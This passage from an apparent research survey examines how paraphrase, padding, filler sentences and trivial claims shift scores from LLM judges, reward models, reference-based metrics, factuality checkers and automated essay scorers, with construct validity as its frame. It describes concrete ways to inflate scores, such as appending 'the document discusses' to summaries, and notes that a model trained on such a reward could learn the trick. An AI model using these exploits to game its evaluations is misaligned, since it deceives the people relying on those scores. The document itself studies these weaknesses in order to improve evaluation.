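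| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.13 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.11 | −0.43 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.52 | +0.74 | +0.52 | −0.59 |

Paraphrasing a report affected GPT-4o mini's scores almost as much as half the report's sentences did. For the other three judges, the effect of paraphrasing was between a fifth and just over a third of the effect of half the sentences. GPT-5 mini is the newer of the two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the larger of the two Anthropic models, and the scores of both held steady under paraphrase on more datasets than those of their counterparts. Better models may therefore give steadier scores, but four models are too few to establish a trend, and all four are older than the best models now available.

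### Reward models

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models with 28 kinds of edit. The edits are applied to RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Some edits follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks around a text. Others imitate natural variation, such as typos, paraphrase by Llama 3 70B, and translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular subjects, for example by swapping the answer formats of two solutions to a math problem.

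The measure is ranking accuracy, the share of items where the model scores the better response higher. If *r* is the model's score, *x* the prompt, *y⁺* and *y⁻* the better and worse responses, and a tilde marks an edited text, the drop over *N* items is

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\big] - \mathbb{1}\big[r(\tilde{x}_i,\tilde{y}_i^+) > r(\tilde{x}_i,\tilde{y}_i^-)\big]\Big),$$

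where the symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Wu and colleagues chose rankings over raw scores because few edits leave quality exactly unchanged. Quotation marks around a response make it look worse, but they should make both responses look equally worse.

This measure differs from a score shift because a drop means that the edit changed the two responses' scores by different amounts. A reward model that added the same bonus to every paraphrase would have no drop. The drop is also a net figure, since a 5-point drop could mean that 5% of pairs went from right to wrong, or that 12% did while 7% went from wrong to right.

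Wu and colleagues tested how edits to the text affected ten of the highest-scoring models on RewardBench. Accuracy fell substantially across models of every type and size, and some edits pushed it below the 50% expected from guessing. Swapping the answer format in math problems lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Among the seven models that output a score, the one with the best original accuracy was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 edits.

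Most of these edits are harsher than paraphrase. The researchers report paraphrase separately for a reward model that they trained in the standard way:

| Part of RewardBench | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, all edits | Drop from paraphrase | Drop from other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points |
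| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points |

A paraphrase can affect two responses unequally. In one example, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better response is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse one lists three animals. The paraphraser could only reverse the order of the better response, but it expanded the worse one from 8 words to 14 by calling the ocean "home to a variety of creatures". A reward model that favors longer or more elegant answers is now more likely to score the worse response higher. The paraphrasing prompt had asked the paraphraser to keep the style, so such an instruction doesn't guarantee that paraphrasing affects both responses equally.

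Safety is the only part where paraphrase hurt scores more than the other edits did on average. In that part, the better response is often a refusal and the worse one is often harmful. A safety-trained paraphraser may soften the harmful response or refuse to reword it, which would make the two responses more alike and the ranking less clear. Wu and colleagues checked only a few edits by hand, so some of the 11.8 points may come from damaged test items.

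### Rewording compared with changes of layout

Dev and colleagues tested both rewording a text and changing only its layout, so the effects of the two can be compared. The table shows how often, on average, four judges gave the expected score. FORTRESS tests responses for misuse that threatens national security or public safety and, like HarmBench, has yes-or-no labels. PERSUADE is the set of graded school essays.

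| Benchmark | Exact copy | Paraphrase | Layout, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 37.5% | 60.0% | 42.5% |
| HarmBench | 68.2% | 71.7% | 55.6% |
| FORTRESS | 83.3% | 57.5% | 78.3% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that judges handle paraphrase better than layout changes. On PERSUADE and HarmBench, the judges matched the expected score less often after layout changes than after paraphrase, but the opposite was true on FORTRESS. On HarmBench, agreement was about 13 points lower for layout changes than for exact copies, while paraphrase did not lower it. On PERSUADE, neither did worse than exact copies. With so few texts per test, most of these gaps could be due to chance.

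The size of the errors on PERSUADE further complicates the conclusion. Across the four judges, the average error was 0.95 grade points after paraphrase, 0.50 after changes to the spaces within lines, and 0.68 after changes to indentation. The judges erred less often after paraphrase than after those two layout changes, but when they did err, they were off by an average of about 2.4 points, compared with about one point for the layout changes. Adding or removing blank lines produced the largest average error, 1.3 points. Blank lines separate paragraphs, and a teacher might also grade an essay differently if its paragraphs ran together.

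Three of the judges made most of the large grading errors on the paraphrased essays. Their grades correlated with the expected grades at only 0.33 to 0.54, compared with 0.96 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, so GPT-4o may have graded them more accurately because their style came from a related model. One or two badly altered essays could also produce this pattern.

Paraphrase looks harmful only on FORTRESS, where agreement is about 26 points lower than for exact copies. FORTRESS has the same weakness as the safety items in *reWordBench*, because a paraphraser may tone down a dangerous response until its label is no longer correct. The judges also gave the expected answer for only half of the FORTRESS responses that a model had rewritten to reverse their label. Either the judges were no better than chance at spotting the reversal, or many of the rewrites hadn't reversed the label.

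### Why LLM judges score paraphrases higher

There are three main explanations for the rise. A paraphrase may read more smoothly, it may be better organized, or it may be in a style familiar to the judge because a model wrote it. Smoother or better-organized text can deserve some extra credit, but a familiar style doesn't. Because model-written prose is usually smooth, the explanations overlap and a single paraphrase test can't separate them, though differences between tests rule out some versions.

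Scores can rise without better organization. GPT-4o gave paraphrased reviews higher scores in 2024 even though the paraphrasers had to keep each review's structure. Letting the model reorganize the text in 2026 didn't produce clearly larger shifts. Scores on the ICLR 2026 reviews rose by 0.25 and 0.17, compared with 0.19 earlier, although the judges and the reviews were different.

A simple preference for the judge's own model family doesn't fit the 2024 results. The GPT-4o judge favored GPT-4o's paraphrases over Llama's on peer reviews but favored Llama's on restaurant reviews, and both gaps are too large to be chance. A family preference might still exist, but something else outweighed it on the restaurant reviews. Llama may have changed the casual prose more. The 2026 results also count against a simple family preference if Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the paraphrases, as it did some of the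 study's other edits. On the first peer-grading set, the score from GPT-4o mini rose almost four times as much as the score from Haiku.

Judges may still have a broader preference for model-written prose, whichever model wrote it. The most suggestive evidence is in the peer-grading table above, where hedging a report and strengthening it each raised the scores from the two Claude models and GPT-5 mini by nearly the same amount as a plain paraphrase. Hedging and strengthening are opposite changes, but in all three edits a model rewrote the text. The higher scores therefore seem to come from the rewriting, through either its smoothness or its familiar style, and to depend little on how strongly the report made its claims.

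How a report is rewritten also affects its score. When a model rewrote the same reports to be more favorable, the scores from the two Claude judges fell by 0.15 and 0.19, GPT-5 mini's stayed the same, and GPT-4o mini's rose by 1.09. A more favorable report may disagree with the reference, and three of the judges apparently detected this or at least didn't reward it.

The effect of paraphrasing also depends on the kind of original text. The medical answers in the 2026 study were already machine-written, so paraphrasing replaced one model's prose with another's. Only two of the four judges scored the paraphrased answers significantly higher, whereas all four did so for peer reviews. Paraphrasing also raised the GPT-4o judge's scores more for restaurant reviews, which are often casual, than for academic reviews. A preference for either smooth or familiar text would predict this pattern, because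 casual human writing is rougher than model prose and also less like it.

Separating the explanations takes edits that change one thing at a time. The table shows which edits should raise the score under each explanation.

| Edit | Smoother prose | Familiar style | Better organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person corrects clumsy sentences and keeps their order | Rise | No change | No change |
| A model rewords text that is already fluent and keeps its order | No change | Rise | No change |
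| A person moves the main points to the top and keeps the wording | No change | No change | Rise |

The first and third edits need a human editor, because a model would add its own style while making the change. The second needs originals that people have rated as fluent and paraphrases that people find no better. If a judge still gives those paraphrases higher scores, neither smoother prose nor better organization can explain the rise. Repeating the test with the two-judge design described earlier would then show whether the higher scores go to one model family's style or to model-written prose in general.

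## What happens to scores when texts are padded?

People rate padded peer reviews higher than the originals. Automatic metrics are less consistent. LLM judges often give peer reviews higher scores when filler is added, but give padded summaries and answers the same or lower scores. Scores from metrics that compare a text with a reference can rise or fall. Adding a single sentence with no content raises the score on several metrics of factual accuracy.

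Researchers lengthen texts with filler, repetition or elaboration. Filler announces or comments on what the text is doing, as in "I will now turn to the weaknesses". Repetition restates something already in the text or its source. Elaboration adds an explanation, an example or a consequence. Filler and repetition are padding and shouldn't raise a score for informativeness, but a higher score after elaboration may be correct. The prompt in *One Bias After Another* produces mostly elaboration, so a reward model that prefers the longer text isn't necessarily biased toward length.

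### People rate padded reviews higher

An earlier survey at a computer-vision conference had found a weak correlation between a review's length and how helpful authors thought it was. That could mean that length impresses authors or that longer reviews contain more. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) separated these explanations with a randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. The researchers chose one review for each of ten papers and lengthened it by hand, from an average of 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned each of 458 evaluators the original or padded version of one review to rate, with the paper at hand. They didn't tell the evaluators that the experiment was about length.

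The researchers padded the reviews by opening each box of the form with a sentence restating its heading, repeating the summary in other sections, writing out the multiple-choice ratings as prose, and copying in the paper's abstract. In one review, the heading "Training efficiency" became "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency".

The average overall rating rose from 3.73 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale, where 3 is "fair" and 4 is "good". The last column of the table shows how often the padded version of a review got the higher rating when different people rated the two versions, with ties counted as half.

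| Rating | Scale | Average rise | Padded version ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 7 points | 0.56 | 64% |
| Coverage | 5 points | 0.83 | 71% |
| Constructiveness | 5 points | 0.37 | 60% |
| Substantiation | 5 points | 0.31 | 59% |
| Understanding | 5 points | 0.25 | 57% |

All of these rises are statistically significant after Holm's correction. Even the 124 more experienced evaluators, who had served as meta-reviewers overseeing the reviews of many papers, gave padded reviews an extra 0.39 points. Ordinary reviewers gave them an extra 0.58, but the groups are too small to show that this difference is real.

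Coverage may have risen most because of the kind of padding used. Evaluators had to judge whether the review commented adequately on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. In the original reviews, a reviewer could deal with these by ticking "3 good". Writing the ticks out as sentences gave evaluators no new information, but it put the words "soundness" and "presentation" into the body of the review, and evaluators might have given credit for that. The copied abstracts could have raised understanding scores in a similar way, by making the reviewer look familiar with the paper, yet those scores rose least.

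Some of the added text may also have helped the reader a little. "My first question pertains to unseen distributions" is wordy, but it tells the authors what the question is about before they reach it. I doubt that signposts like this are worth half a point in a review almost three times as long, but ruling that out would require testing each kind of padding separately.

The 95% interval for the 64% figure runs from 60% to 69%. It accounts for the choice of evaluators but not for the choice of reviews, of which there were only ten. The original reviews were fairly short and the trial tested only one amount of padding, so it can't show whether 50 extra words would help, or whether 500 would help a review that was already long. The evaluators were volunteers who hadn't reviewed the paper themselves, and people who know a paper well may be harder to impress.

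Even so, this is strong evidence that padding can raise human ratings, which complicates using those ratings to validate metrics. The study also found a larger bias among authors, who rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.41 points higher than similar reviews that recommended rejecting it.

### Metrics that compare a text with a reference

Xu and colleagues modeled their 2024 padding on this trial. They added fixed introductions to each review, which contain about 190 words, nearly all filler. The short generated summaries of strengths and weaknesses in these introductions are repetition, though they may add new content, as described earlier. The table gives the score shifts on the ICLR 2023 reviews.

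| Metric | Shift (SMD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | +0.105 | +0.069 to +0.140 |
| BERTScore | +0.064 | +0.042 to +0.086 |
| BLEU | −0.165 | −0.230 to −0.101 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.196 | −0.241 to −0.151 |
| BARTScore, precision | −0.439 | −0.446 to −0.433 |

ROUGE-L usually combines precision and recall into one score. If *L* is the length of the longest shared word sequence and *N* is the number of words in the candidate and the reference together, the score is

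$$F = \frac{2L}{N}.$$

Suppose that filler adds *w* words to the candidate and *m* words to the shared sequence. The score rises only if

$$\frac{m}{w} > \frac{F}{2}.$$

For filler not to lower the score of a review at 0.20, at least a tenth of the added words must extend the match. If 200 words of filler add only ten matches, or a twentieth, the score falls. The same filler would raise the score of a review at 0.05, because its threshold is lower and common words such as "the" and "of" are enough to pass it. Filler therefore helps most when a text has little in common with its reference.

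BLEU rewards filler differently, through its penalty for short candidates. If a candidate has *c* words and the reference has *r*, with *c* smaller than *r*, BLEU multiplies the score by exp(1 − *r*/*c*). When 50 words that match nothing are added to a 100-word candidate with a 200-word reference, the matching fractions shrink by about a third, but the multiplier rises from 0.37 to 0.72, so the score goes up by about 30%. If the reference had also been 100 words long, there would have been no penalty to reduce, and the same padding would have lowered the score by about a third.

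BLEU's response to padding depends heavily on the dataset. In their 2026 experiments, Xu and colleagues added fixed sentences, rather than generated summaries, to the end of each text. This padding raised BLEU by 0.41 standard deviations on one set of peer-grading reports and lowered it by 1.44 on another. It made practically no difference on the ICLR 2026 reviews.

The fall in the precision version of BARTScore is probably due to length, since every extra token lowers a sum of log-probabilities. Dividing by the number of tokens could reverse the result. In this invented example, the filler is more predictable than the review, as stock phrases usually are:

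| Text | Tokens | Average log-probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 300 | −3.0 | −900 |
| Filler | 200 | −2.0 | −400 |
| Padded review | 500 | −2.6 | −1,300 |

Padding worsens the total but improves the average. The very narrow interval for BARTScore fits this explanation, since adding nearly the same words to every review subtracts nearly the same amount from every score. BARTScore passes the padding test only because it gives shorter texts higher scores.

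BERTScore changed least in 2026 when texts were padded, by no more than 0.12 in either direction on any of the seven datasets. Deleting every second sentence also changed it little, by −0.17 to +0.12, so its stability under padding can't be counted as a good result.

The resistance of the mutual-information metric GEM to this padding depended partly on the language model that preprocessed the reviews. Before GEM compares two reviews, the model condenses each into short judgments, such as "The reviewer criticizes the lack of baselines", which should remove filler. When GPT-4o condensed the reviews in the 2024 study, padding lowered GEM scores by 0.063. When Llama 3.2 90B condensed them, padding raised GEM scores by 0.138, more than it raised the GPT-4o judge's scores. Llama may have left some of the filler in, or turned the generated summaries into extra judgments.

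### LLM judges and filler

Padding raised the GPT-4o judge's scores by 0.105, about a twelfth as much as deleting half the sentences lowered them. This rise is almost the same size as the SMD of 0.10 in the earlier worked example, which was enough to decide most close comparisons on a leaderboard.

People seem to have reacted more strongly than GPT-4o. The 64% in the trial by Goldberg and colleagues corresponds to an SMD of about 0.5. Part of the gap comes from the design, since their padding was more than twice as long and they compared two versions of the same review, so differences in quality between reviews couldn't hide the effect. The figures therefore don't show that GPT-4o is less susceptible than people.

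The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues used four judges and purer filler. For every dataset except the first, the table shows only whether the rise in GPT-4o mini's scores was significant.

| Dataset | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer grading, set 1 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.04 | +0.30 |
| Peer grading, set 2 | −0.28 | −0.77 | +0.10 | Significant rise |
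| ICLR 2026 reviews | −0.02 | +0.14 | +0.05 | Significant rise |
| News summaries | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.02 | No significant rise |
| Opinion summaries | −0.37 | −0.52 | −0.05 | No significant rise |
| Long answers to questions | −0.05 | −0.08 | +0.06 | No significant rise |
| Medical answers | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 | No significant rise |

Filler significantly raised the score in 7 of the 12 combinations of judge and peer-review dataset, and in none of the 16 combinations with summaries or answers. Paraphrase significantly raised the same judges' scores much more often, in 22 of all 28 combinations.

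A likely reason for the difference between kinds of text is that filler looks more natural in a review. Reviewers write sentences about the aims of their review, and a judge scoring thoroughness could count them as substance. A summary is meant to be short, so an empty sentence is an obvious defect, and it also makes up a larger share of the text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because both peer-grading sets consist of student reports, yet the two Claude judges rewarded filler in the first set and penalized it in the second.

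Scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 0.77 on the second set, almost as much as when half the sentences were missing (0.80). Xu and colleagues count this as a pass because the score didn't rise. Some penalty is fair if the construct includes concision, but one nearly as large as the penalty for losing half the content is hard to defend under any construct. It would also mislead anyone using the judge to compare a concise reviewer with a wordy one who noticed more.

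GPT-4o mini was again the easiest judge to influence. On the first peer-grading set, adding filler raised its scores by about half as much as deleting half the sentences lowered them.

### Differences among judge families

*Judging the Judges* compared five judges from four developers on the same 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, the longer answer was about 2.8 times as long as the shorter one. The study treats only a tie as unbiased. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

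| Judge | Bias score | Verdicts for longer minus verdicts for shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly prefer longer answers. Even if neither ever called a tie, chance would produce margins this large less than 1% of the time. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. Claude's preference for shorter answers rests on a margin of six pairs, which would be significant only if nearly all its other verdicts were ties. The figures for Llama and both Gemini models contradict one of the main claims of *Judging the Judges*, that all five judges prefer conciseness.

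All five judges preferred the complete answer to a cut version in at least 88% of the 25 control pairs. Llama and Gemini can therefore detect missing content, but they also favor longer answers. If some of the expanded answers contained real elaboration, that preference would be partly justified, and a judge that always called a tie would be overlooking the added content.

GPT-4o was neutral in this pairwise comparison but gave padded reviews higher scores in 2024. The difference between the tasks could explain this. A judge comparing two versions can notice that the longer one makes the same points, while a judge scoring one review at a time has to recognize filler without a shorter version for comparison. A model that shows no length preference in pairs may therefore still give padded texts higher scores when it rates them one at a time.

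The 2026 results are consistent with Claude models tending to score padded text lower, but only outside peer review. Filler significantly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores on four datasets and raised them on two, both of peer reviews. Each study tested only one or two models per developer, so it is unclear whether these patterns hold for a whole model family or only for particular versions. The results do show that one judge's response to padding is a poor predictor of another's.

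### An empty sentence can raise a factuality score

Padding also affects metrics that measure something much narrower than overall quality. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that score whether a summary is consistent with its source document, most of them on a scale from 0 to 1. To find promising filler, they took the top fifth of summaries by each metric's score and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them, such as "document discusses". Accurate summaries may well use such phrases more often, since a summary that only names what a document discusses makes few claims that could be wrong.

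They then tried two pieces of filler, the unfinished sentence "the document discusses" and an assertion such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses," whose wording varied slightly between metrics. Neither contains a fact from the source. The assertion may also be false, since the summary may be wrong. Read literally, it has the relation backwards too, because a consistent summary is one that the document entails. A strict metric could therefore justifiably lower the score when the assertion is added.

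The results split the metrics into three groups:

| Metric | How it works | Effect of the filler |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | Tests whether the source entails the summary | Large rise |
| UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck | Models trained to evaluate text or check claims against a source | Large rise |
| QuestEval | Generates questions and compares answers | Not among the metrics classed as easy to game |
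| GPT-4o mini | Follows a prompt to score consistency | Hardly any change |

For the four metrics with a large rise, the filler alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the summaries it replaced. Adding it to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.10 to 0.15 points, about as much as when people corrected the summary's factual errors. This increase was often larger than the difference in score between summaries by small models, such as Mistral-7B, and large ones, such as GPT-4. SummaC-Conv's score rose when filler was added but didn't change when errors were corrected.

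QuestEval's result is less reassuring than it looks, because its scores didn't change meaningfully after the corrections either. Only the prompted GPT-4o mini responded to corrections but not to filler.

For each of the four susceptible metrics, Ramprasad and Wallace give an example chosen to show the effect clearly. The last column, which isn't in their paper, is the plain average of the summary's score and the filler's score.

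| Metric | Summary | Filler | Summary with filler | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the padded summary's score is almost exactly the average, as it would be if the metric scored each sentence separately and averaged the results. In that case, the filler raises the summary's score without raising the doubtful sentence's own score. Adding three words of filler to the MiniCheck summary, which claims that water has a "structural memory", raised its score from almost zero to nearly half. SummaC-Conv and AlignScore gave scores above the average, so something besides averaging is raising them.

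One objection is that no real summarizer would write "the document discusses" and stop, so the test uses texts unlike anything the metrics were built for. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people use these metrics on arbitrary summaries. Their reply is stronger when a metric is used as a training reward, since the model could easily learn to end every summary with such a sentence.

### Trivial claims in scores that average over claims

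Dilution is easiest to see in a metric that splits a text into atomic claims, checks each one and reports the share that is supported. Suppose a text makes *n* claims and a share *p* of them is supported. Adding *k* trivial claims that pass the check changes the score by

$$\frac{p\,n + k}{n + k} - p = \frac{k(1 - p)}{n + k}.$$

The shift is always positive unless every claim was already supported, and it is largest for the least accurate texts. Here is what different edits do to a text with ten claims, six of them supported:

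| Edit | Supported claims | All claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Correct one false claim | 7 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Add five trivial claims that pass the check | 11 | 15 | 0.73 |
| Repeat the six supported claims, counted again | 12 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Add five claims that the checker rejects | 6 | 15 | 0.40 |
| Add five claims that the checker skips | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |

Adding five trivial claims raises the score more than correcting one false claim, even though all four false claims remain. In general, padding raises the score more than one correction when *k* exceeds *n*/(*n*(1 − *p*) − 1), which is 3.3 in this example, so four trivial claims are enough. The exception is a text with only one false claim, because correcting it gives a perfect score, which no number of trivial claims can achieve.

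The last two rows show that whether padding raises or lowers the score depends on how the metric treats claims that the source doesn't mention. "Peer review is an important part of science" is true, but a checker that accepts only what the source document supports should reject it and lower the padded text's score, while a checker that relies on general knowledge would accept it. To game a source-based metric, a writer would therefore have to repeat claims or add trivial ones from the source, such as its title or date.

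LLM checkers don't always distinguish between what the source supports and what is true. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o mini source documents altered to contradict well-known facts, along with two summaries, one that matched the altered source and one that was true. It scored the true but unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unsupported summaries when the source was accurate. The effect is small, but it suggests that a checker told to rely on the source may sometimes accept a trivial truth that the source never mentions.

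An experiment by Ramprasad and Wallace comes close to a direct test of dilution. They took summaries with known errors and had a language model add the sentence from the source that was least relevant to the summary. The added sentence was accurate, but the error remained. Scores rose disproportionately on every metric except QuestEval and the prompted GPT-4o mini, in many cases by at least as much as when the error was corrected. Not all of these metrics count claims, so the experiment doesn't measure the size of the effect for one that does, but the scores moved in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

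The added sentence tells the reader something the summary had left out, so it isn't strictly padding. If the metric is meant to measure the share of statements that are supported, the higher score is correct. But people who use a factuality metric usually want to know whether a summary will mislead its readers, and reading a true sentence afterward doesn't help someone who believes the false one.

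Counting how many of a reference's claims appear in the candidate instead removes this incentive, because trivial claims don't raise the score unless the reference makes them too. False claims don't lower the score either, so this metric can't replace an accuracy check on its own.

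## What does a rise in score say about a metric's validity?

When padding raises a metric's score, it is tempting to conclude that the metric doesn't measure quality. That argument has three premises:

1. The metric's purpose is to measure a construct, C.
2. The edit left C unchanged.
3. The score rose reliably.

If all three are true, the score depends on something other than C, because a score that depended only on C and random noise would be the same on average for two texts with the same C.

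Each premise can be false. If nobody has defined C more precisely than "quality", almost any edit might have changed it. A paraphrase may have improved the text, and a rise in a small sample may be due to chance. Even if the premises are true, a metric can depend partly on something irrelevant and still depend mostly on C.

### Construct validity

In educational testing, construct validity concerns whether scores mean what people take them to mean. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. On this view, we have to specify what a ROUGE score is supposed to show before we can judge whether ROUGE is valid. A high ROUGE score is good evidence that two summaries share words, but much weaker evidence that either is accurate.

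Messick describes two main threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of what it should measure. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, which is reliable variation in scores caused by something the test isn't meant to measure. Random noise doesn't count as construct-irrelevant variance, so the argument holds only if the rise in score is reliable.

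Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. A history test full of difficult prose gives poor readers scores too low for their knowledge of history, which Messick calls irrelevant difficulty. A sight-reading test gives musicians who already know the piece scores that are too high, which he calls irrelevant easiness. A judge that rewards filler creates irrelevant easiness for wordy writers, and a metric that penalizes paraphrase creates irrelevant difficulty for anyone who words a point unusually.

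A score shift is not itself irrelevant variance, though. It shows that a metric responds to a feature, but the effect on ordinary scores also depends on how much that feature varies between texts. Suppose that

$$S = C + bF + \varepsilon,$$

where *S* is the score, *F* the number of filler words, *b* the gain per word and *ε* noise. If filler is unrelated to C and to the noise, its share of the variance in scores is

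$$\frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}.$$

Suppose 200 words of filler raise the score by 0.1 standard deviations. If the amount of filler in ordinary reviews has a standard deviation of 20 words, filler accounts for only 0.01% of the variance in scores. If some reviewers start to pad heavily and that standard deviation grows to 400 words, the share rises to about 4%. A metric's scores can therefore become less valid when writers change their behavior, even if the metric stays the same.

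### The precedent of automated essay scoring

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, faced these questions long before LLM judges existed. Its essay-scoring program, e-rater, measures features such as grammatical errors, vocabulary and organization, and combines them in a linear regression to predict a score. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) objects that these features are only proxies. Long, rare words stand in for a good vocabulary, and the number and length of paragraphs stand in for development and organization. Perelman compares them to a room lined with books, which suggests a well-read owner even though anyone can buy books by the shelf.

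In an early ETS study, experts tried to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) report in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that raising the score was easier than lowering it, and that repeating the same paragraphs was enough to raise it. According to Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), ETS responded by sending essays with this kind of repetition straight to human raters.

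Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues studied stock phrases in a later paper, *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* (2013). They ran software that detects "shell language", the ready-made phrases that frame an argument, on more than 200,000 GRE essays and used it to select essays for rescoring. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. This is weaker evidence than they would have got by adding stock phrases to essays and comparing the scores before and after, because essays full of stock phrases probably differ from other essays in many ways.

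ETS researchers edited essays in a 2014 study of word choice, *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*. According to Cahill and colleagues, software replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score, and only a fraction scored higher. Perelman replies that the software changed too few words, since 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

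Perelman and three students built the BABEL Generator, which writes grammatical nonsense full of rare words. He submitted 38 of its essays to a GRE practice site that used e-rater, and 16 got the top score of 6. Fourteen of those 16 had 950 to 999 words. The essays show that a meaningless text can get full marks. Because they combine great length, rare words and tidy grammar, they don't show how much each proxy contributed to the score.

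In response, Cahill and colleagues at ETS trained a classifier that separated BABEL essays from genuine ones with 100% accuracy and flagged only 76 of 434,656 essays from real tests. Human experts had already given those 76 the lowest score or marked them as unscorable. Perelman objects that students couldn't run the generator during an exam but can memorize rare words and pad their paragraphs. The detector makes the scores safer to use by removing BABEL essays, but it doesn't change how long, rare words affect e-rater's scores for the remaining essays.

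*Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), an ETS patent filed in 2014, describes a more systematic test. The researchers calculated the "score lift", the average score after an edit minus the average before, for three scoring programs on answers to ten prompts. The edits repeated the answer, inserted words from the prompt or inserted academic vocabulary. The researchers also searched for the combination of edits that raised scores most. Repeating the answer two extra times raised one program's scores by an average of 0.18 points, while the best combination raised that program's scores by more than a full point on four of the ten prompts. Testing each edit separately can therefore make a metric look much less susceptible to such edits than it is.

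### Is fluency part of quality?

A defender of an LLM judge can argue that a paraphrased review deserves its higher score because it reads better. Messick concedes that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". For example, skill in explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a broader test of mathematical ability.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, show how the construct being measured determines whether a rise in score counts against a metric. They tested an LLM-based scorer for a situational judgment test, in which students explain how they would handle a conflict or another difficulty at work or in class. The test is meant to measure skills such as collaboration, so writing style is irrelevant. Walsh and Ivan edited 545 answers and scored them again on the test's five-point scale.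 The last two columns of the table give a plausible reading of what each construct requires.

| Edit | Shift (SMD) | Should a judgment test's score change? | Should a writing test's score change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the skill being tested | −0.01 | No | Perhaps a small fall |
| Restate the scenario | +0.01 | No | Perhaps a fall |
| Add a stock promise to be respectful | +0.16 | Debatable | No |
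| Repeat the whole answer | −0.24 | No | Fall |
| Simplify to a third-grade reading level | −0.19 | No | Probably a fall |
| Raise to a first-year college reading level | +0.10 | No | Perhaps a rise |

The simplest and most sophisticated versions of the answers were ten grade levels apart, but their average scores differed by only 0.33 points. Such a small difference is desirable in a test of judgment, but a writing test that separated the versions so little would probably underrepresent its construct. Even for the judgment test, part of the difference may be justified. The simplest versions were about a fifth shorter than the originals, so GPT-5 mini may have dropped some content when it rewrote them.

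The stock promise is harder to classify. Walsh and Ivan acknowledge that a student who writes "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" has described relevant behavior, but also that anyone could memorize the sentence. If it raises the score whatever the scenario, the test is partly measuring whether students have memorized it.

If fluency counts as part of quality, paraphrasing can justify some rise in score, but not a rise of every size. Paraphrasing raised GPT-4o mini's scores on one set of peer-grading reports almost as much as deleting half the sentences lowered them. Anyone who defends that rise has to accept that better wording adds nearly as much quality as half the content does. They also can't treat the score as a measure of informativeness, since a system could rank first because it writes smoothly.

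### If human raters reward padding too

Padding also raised human ratings in the trial by Goldberg and colleagues, so a metric that copies human raters will have the same bias. This is a flaw if the metric is meant to measure the quality that ratings are supposed to reflect, but arguably not if it is meant only to predict the ratings.

Suppose that quality *Q* and filler *F* are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, and that human ratings are *Q* + 0.5*F*. A metric that measures quality perfectly then does worse on the usual validation test than one that copies the raters' bias:

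| Metric | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| *Q* + 0.5*F* | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A developer who chose between these metrics by their correlation with ratings would choose the biased one. Correcting its bias would lower the correlation, so the metric would appear to have gotten worse.

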